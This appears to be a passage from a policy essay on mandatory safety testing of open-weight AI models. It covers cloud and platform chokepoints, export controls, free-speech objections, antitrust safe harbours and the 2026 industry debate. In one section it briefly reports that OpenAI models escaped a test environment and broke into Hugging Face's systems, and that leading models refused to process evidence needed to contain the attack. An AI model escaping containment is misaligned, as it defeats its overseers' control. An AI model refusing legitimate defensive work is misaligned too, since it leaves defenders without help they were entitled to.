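In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that acting against platforms would work because most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. This answers the usual objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding people. A ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies wouldn't want to use it.

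How well this works depends on the size of the model. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download them in about three and a half hours, so even a short delay in removing them would let many people download copies. But just holding the weights in memory would take about 20 processors, each able to run gpt-oss-120b on its own. Few people own that much hardware, so cloud companies are a chokepoint for the largest models, though much less so for a model that fits on one processor.

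Cloud companies also don't necessarily know what their customers run. They can stop offering a listed model themselves, but a customer who rents a bare machine can load a renamed or slightly retrained copy. The United States earlier proposed making cloud companies report some foreign customers who trained powerful models, but never adopted the rule. Platforms have a similar problem with altered copies. They could do more by asking for a test record before accepting a new large model, though the developer could still upload it to a site in another country.

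#### Purchasers and businesses

Even without a general testing law, governments can refuse to buy products built on untested models. A refusal would matter to Microsoft or Nvidia, but hardly to a Chinese company that sells nothing to American agencies. The agencies also need a legally defensible reason. After Anthropic refused some military and surveillance uses of its models, the US government designated it a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred agencies and contractors from dealing with it. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, reports that a judge blocked the sanctions, which could have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. A purchasing rule would be easier to defend in court if it relied on a published test that applied to every seller.

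Businesses that deploy models are easy to find and have records to inspect. ComplexDiscovery advises those working in both the EU and the United States to check which licence they have, whether the provider has published its training summary and copyright policy, and whether their own fine-tuning could make them a provider. A regulator could have them check the model's test results as well.

But these businesses are rarely the ones misusing models, and some need open models for defence. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said it used a Chinese open model to help contain the attack, because the leading American models refused to process the evidence. A strict ban on untested models could have prevented Hugging Face from doing this.

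### Export controls before and after publication

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The US Commerce Department first enforced them against an AI model on 12 June 2026, when it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, explains that such a letter imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this letter covered any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

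Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) cites the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere.

Those were hosted models, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says it is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. Weights fit export law more naturally because a file crosses the border. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), also on Lawfare, argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints".

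Before publication, a government can enforce testing through the developer. One company holds the weights, so the government knows whom to order, and it could make an export licence depend on test results. But existing rules tend to exempt open-weight releases. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations on the export control list, but it exempted "published" weights, so a developer could escape the control by publishing the model. *The Open Weight Paradox* lists this exemption among three provisions that made the rule largely symbolic. The Trump administration hasn't enforced the rule, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. A workable rule would have to require a licence for the first upload, and it would still mostly bind American companies.

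Export controls can't restrict a model's weights after publication, but they can restrict the hardware needed to run the model or train the next one. The United States could, for instance, cut off chips to a developer that refused to test. This threat is weaker against Chinese developers, who have less to lose because the United States already restricts sales of its best chips to China.

Export controls also do little about misuse by people in the exporting country. An article in Just Security recommended instead that each model undergo a risk assessment with independent oversight, and that only vetted researchers get access if the risk is high. This is close to a testing duty, and it would apply wherever anyone misusing the model lived.

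### Are model weights speech?

If an American agency could block a release because of a bad test result, the developer might argue that the block violated its right to free speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, rules that require people to get official permission before they speak. If weights aren't speech, Congress has much more freedom to require a licence.

The closest precedents concern encryption software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the US government said he needed an export licence. As a 2024 article in Lawfare recounts, an appeals panel held that the program's source code was expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect it. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the court could rule. The opinion is not binding, though other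 courts have often cited it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

In the 2024 article, Alan Rozenshtein argues that weights are mainly instructions for machines, because hardly anyone reads a file of 100 billion numbers, whereas programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read. Another Lawfare article takes the opposite view, that a language model has a claim to be treated as pure speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, arguing that a model's answers aren't really messages from one person to another but accepting that some laws on AI systems and their weights could be unconstitutional.

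Rozenshtein's view seems the most convincing for a raw file of weights, though the case is less clear for a model trained to express a political opinion. Even supporters of strict regulation expect a First Amendment dispute. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they still classify restrictions on open release as a prior restraint.

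Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests a way to proceed without settling the question, which is to build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme from the start. Existing case law gives a good idea of what these would be. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a short review and a prompt court decision, and made the censor go to court and prove its case. A licensing scheme for weights could follow this by:

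- setting specific danger thresholds in law, so that officials can't block a model because they dislike its developer
- giving the agency a fixed deadline, after which the developer may publish unless the agency has gone to court
- making the agency prove the danger to a judge, who could see secret test results
- restricting only the weights, and leaving the developer free to publish its research and criticise the decision

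A dangerous model could be released if the tests ran past the deadline. The time limit should therefore start only when the developer has handed over the weights and all the required results.

The current American review framework has few of these protections. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...*, noted that the framework was still unpublished in October. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the scheme as backed by the threat of immediate export controls, which would weaken a government defense that it is voluntary.

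In *Responsibility follows control*, a post on his site dri.es, Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source project Drupal, argues that a release should be blocked only if safeguards in products and rules on their use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time. Hacking and pandemics could plausibly meet that condition, since an attacker can ignore the safeguards and the rules.

Requiring developers only to publish their results could also be challenged. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that state laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test case. A duty to publish a standard test score is probably easier to defend than a duty to publish an opinion about how dangerous the model is, because American courts give governments more room to require factual disclosures from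 businesses.

### A safe harbour in place of a mandate

A government could avoid some of these disputes by offering developers something in return for testing. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed offering them a safe harbour from antitrust law, which the large AI companies want from Congress. It would protect them from liability when they cooperate on security. Competitors that make agreements with each other risk breaking antitrust law, even if their purpose is safety. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to stop this risk from deterring legitimate cooperation.

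The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a protection that would let a company work with its rivals on safety and on preventing theft and distillation of their most advanced models. To claim it, the company would have to commit to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each version would have to pass independent risk evaluations before release.

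The public would get a steady supply of tested American models. The think tank argues that Chinese models succeed largely because they are cheap, since many hosting companies compete to offer the same free weights. It also argues that developers can't plan around American releases because they are occasional and voluntary.

The proposal is attractive because a company would have to pass an outside test before publishing a model, not just report that it had run one. A shared suite would help, since otherwise each company could look for a lenient evaluator. But the schedule creates a risk, because a company that had promised a model by June and needed to publish it to keep its legal protection would pressure the evaluators to pass it. The law should let the company miss a date without penalty if the model fails.

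It is also unclear how much the companies need the protection. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. If so, they might not accept burdensome conditions to gain a little more room. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

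The offer's larger limitation is that it appeals only to companies that want to cooperate with American rivals. Moonshot would gain nothing from it, and neither would a start-up that has no plans to cooperate. Hedlin's proposed payments to developers of safe American models would attract more developers but cost the public much more. Both schemes could increase the number of tested models without reducing the number of untested ones.

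### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

On 22 July 2026, nearly 200 start-ups asked the Trump administration not to ban Chinese open models. Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. OpenAI and Google soon signed too, and by 3 August Microsoft's page for the letter listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

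The original version of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It admits that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

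Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Meta and Mistral publish them. Still, in their letter the signatories oppose prohibition but not testing, and they ask the government to invest in shared evaluation frameworks, which a testing duty would need.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do little to prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

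Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He proposed mandatory tests of cyber, biological and alignment risks for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He also wanted tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

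A testing duty is a better answer than a ban because it allows the disputed claim about attackers and defenders to be investigated for each model. But Amodei didn't say what should happen to an open model that fails. If the rule required safeguards that nobody could remove, no open model could pass, and the testing duty would amount to a ban on the strongest ones. MacCarthy is more explicit. He wants to ban models that fail and to apply the same tests to open and closed models.

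Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since it publishes no open-weight models and competes with companies that do. Masnick (2026), on the blog Techdirt, accused it of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good", referring to open models. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* calls Anthropic's position defensible in principle but says it also suits a well-funded laboratory. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, and other critics saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape safety rules to keep out competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, raised the same concern in November, when cheaper Chinese models were eroding the large American companies' advantage.

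These interests are a good reason not to let either side write the tests. But they don't make the case for testing wrong, and the same goes for Nvidia's chip sales and the case for open weights.

### Would the duty crush small developers?

Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* raises a concern about small companies, mostly as users of models. It predicts that the burden of restricting Chinese models would fall on start-ups that build on open ones. A testing duty would affect these start-ups much less than a ban, because they would lose only the models that failed the tests or that nobody had tested.

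Small developers have a more direct complaint, since a university laboratory can't afford the team of biologists that a large company can. The usual reply is to exempt developers who use less than a set amount of computation. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, at $2 an hour for a processor that performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second. Any company that reaches it has therefore spent a good deal on computing and could probably afford some testing.

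A threshold based on computation misses small distilled models, so a short public screening test, like the one for modifiers, could determine which developers have to run the full suite. Computing costs shouldn't be a serious obstacle, since ten attempts at a long simulated attack would cost about $12, based on AISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Exempting developers because they are volunteers is riskier. Slater points to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, which largely excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity and sets lighter rules for some organisations that maintain it. This approach makes sense for ordinary software, but a model that can help make a weapon is just as dangerous when a volunteer releases it for free.

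Public funding is a better way to help small developers. A government institute could run the expensive specialist tests, charging large developers but not small ones. California's $500 million revenue limit would then determine who pays for the tests instead of who is exempt from the main duties. The institute would need enough staff to meet fixed deadlines, because a start-up could run out of money while waiting.

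The Washington Examiner published an objection that Americans shouldn't need federal permission to publish weights or face indefinite liability for what strangers build with them. Funding can't resolve this objection. The concern about liability is fair, and a duty to test before release doesn't require such liability. The concern about permission applies to any rule that can block a release, however little the test costs.

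### Would untested foreign models take over?

Critics also warn that if the United States slows its own open models, the rest of the world will use Chinese ones. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* and an article in Just Security both make this argument. Events in June gave it some support. The day after the government restricted Anthropic's models, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence. A day later, according to Lawfare, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

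That timing doesn't show that the restriction caused either release, since both models must have been in preparation for some time. The restriction was also far harsher than a testing duty, because it cut off existing customers without warning. Tests as long as the EU's Code suggests would take about a month, and a developer could do some of them during training. American developers are unlikely to lose the market over a month's delay. The harder case is an American model that fails the tests while a Chinese one with the same abilities is free to download.

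Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues roughly that foreign open models will stay available whatever American policy is, and that someone trying to build a weapon also needs laboratory skills, equipment and materials. The need for a laboratory is a good reason to control materials as well as models, but it is less reassuring about hacking, where a model can carry out much of the attack itself.

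MacCarthy proposes making the tests a condition of access to the American market for every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic. American developers would then not be at a disadvantage at home. Open weights make this easier to enforce because the foreign developer doesn't have to cooperate. Once the weights are public, a cloud company that wants to sell access to the model could pay for the tests, or a government institute could run them. The cloud company can also add filters and monitoring, so a regulator could let it host a model that would be too dangerous to offer for download.

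How much pressure a developer would feel from losing American hosts depends on how it makes money. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from companies that earn large revenues from reselling access to the model, so Moonshot could lose income if American hosts dropped the model. Z.AI would lose less, because it released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets hosts sell access without paying Z.AI.

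A market condition also can't stop a criminal abroad from downloading a model, and it doesn't bind Rio de Janeiro. If the condition excluded a model that the rest of the world could use safely, American firms would pay more for the same work, as the start-ups warned. It should therefore exclude only models so dangerous that they would be disqualified even if they were American.

MacCarthy and Amodei agree that testing must include China to be fully effective. MacCarthy thinks the United States gives up leverage by exempting open models from its own review, and notes that the two countries already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scams. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. If China required tests before release, other governments could check many of the reported results by running the tests on the published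 weights.
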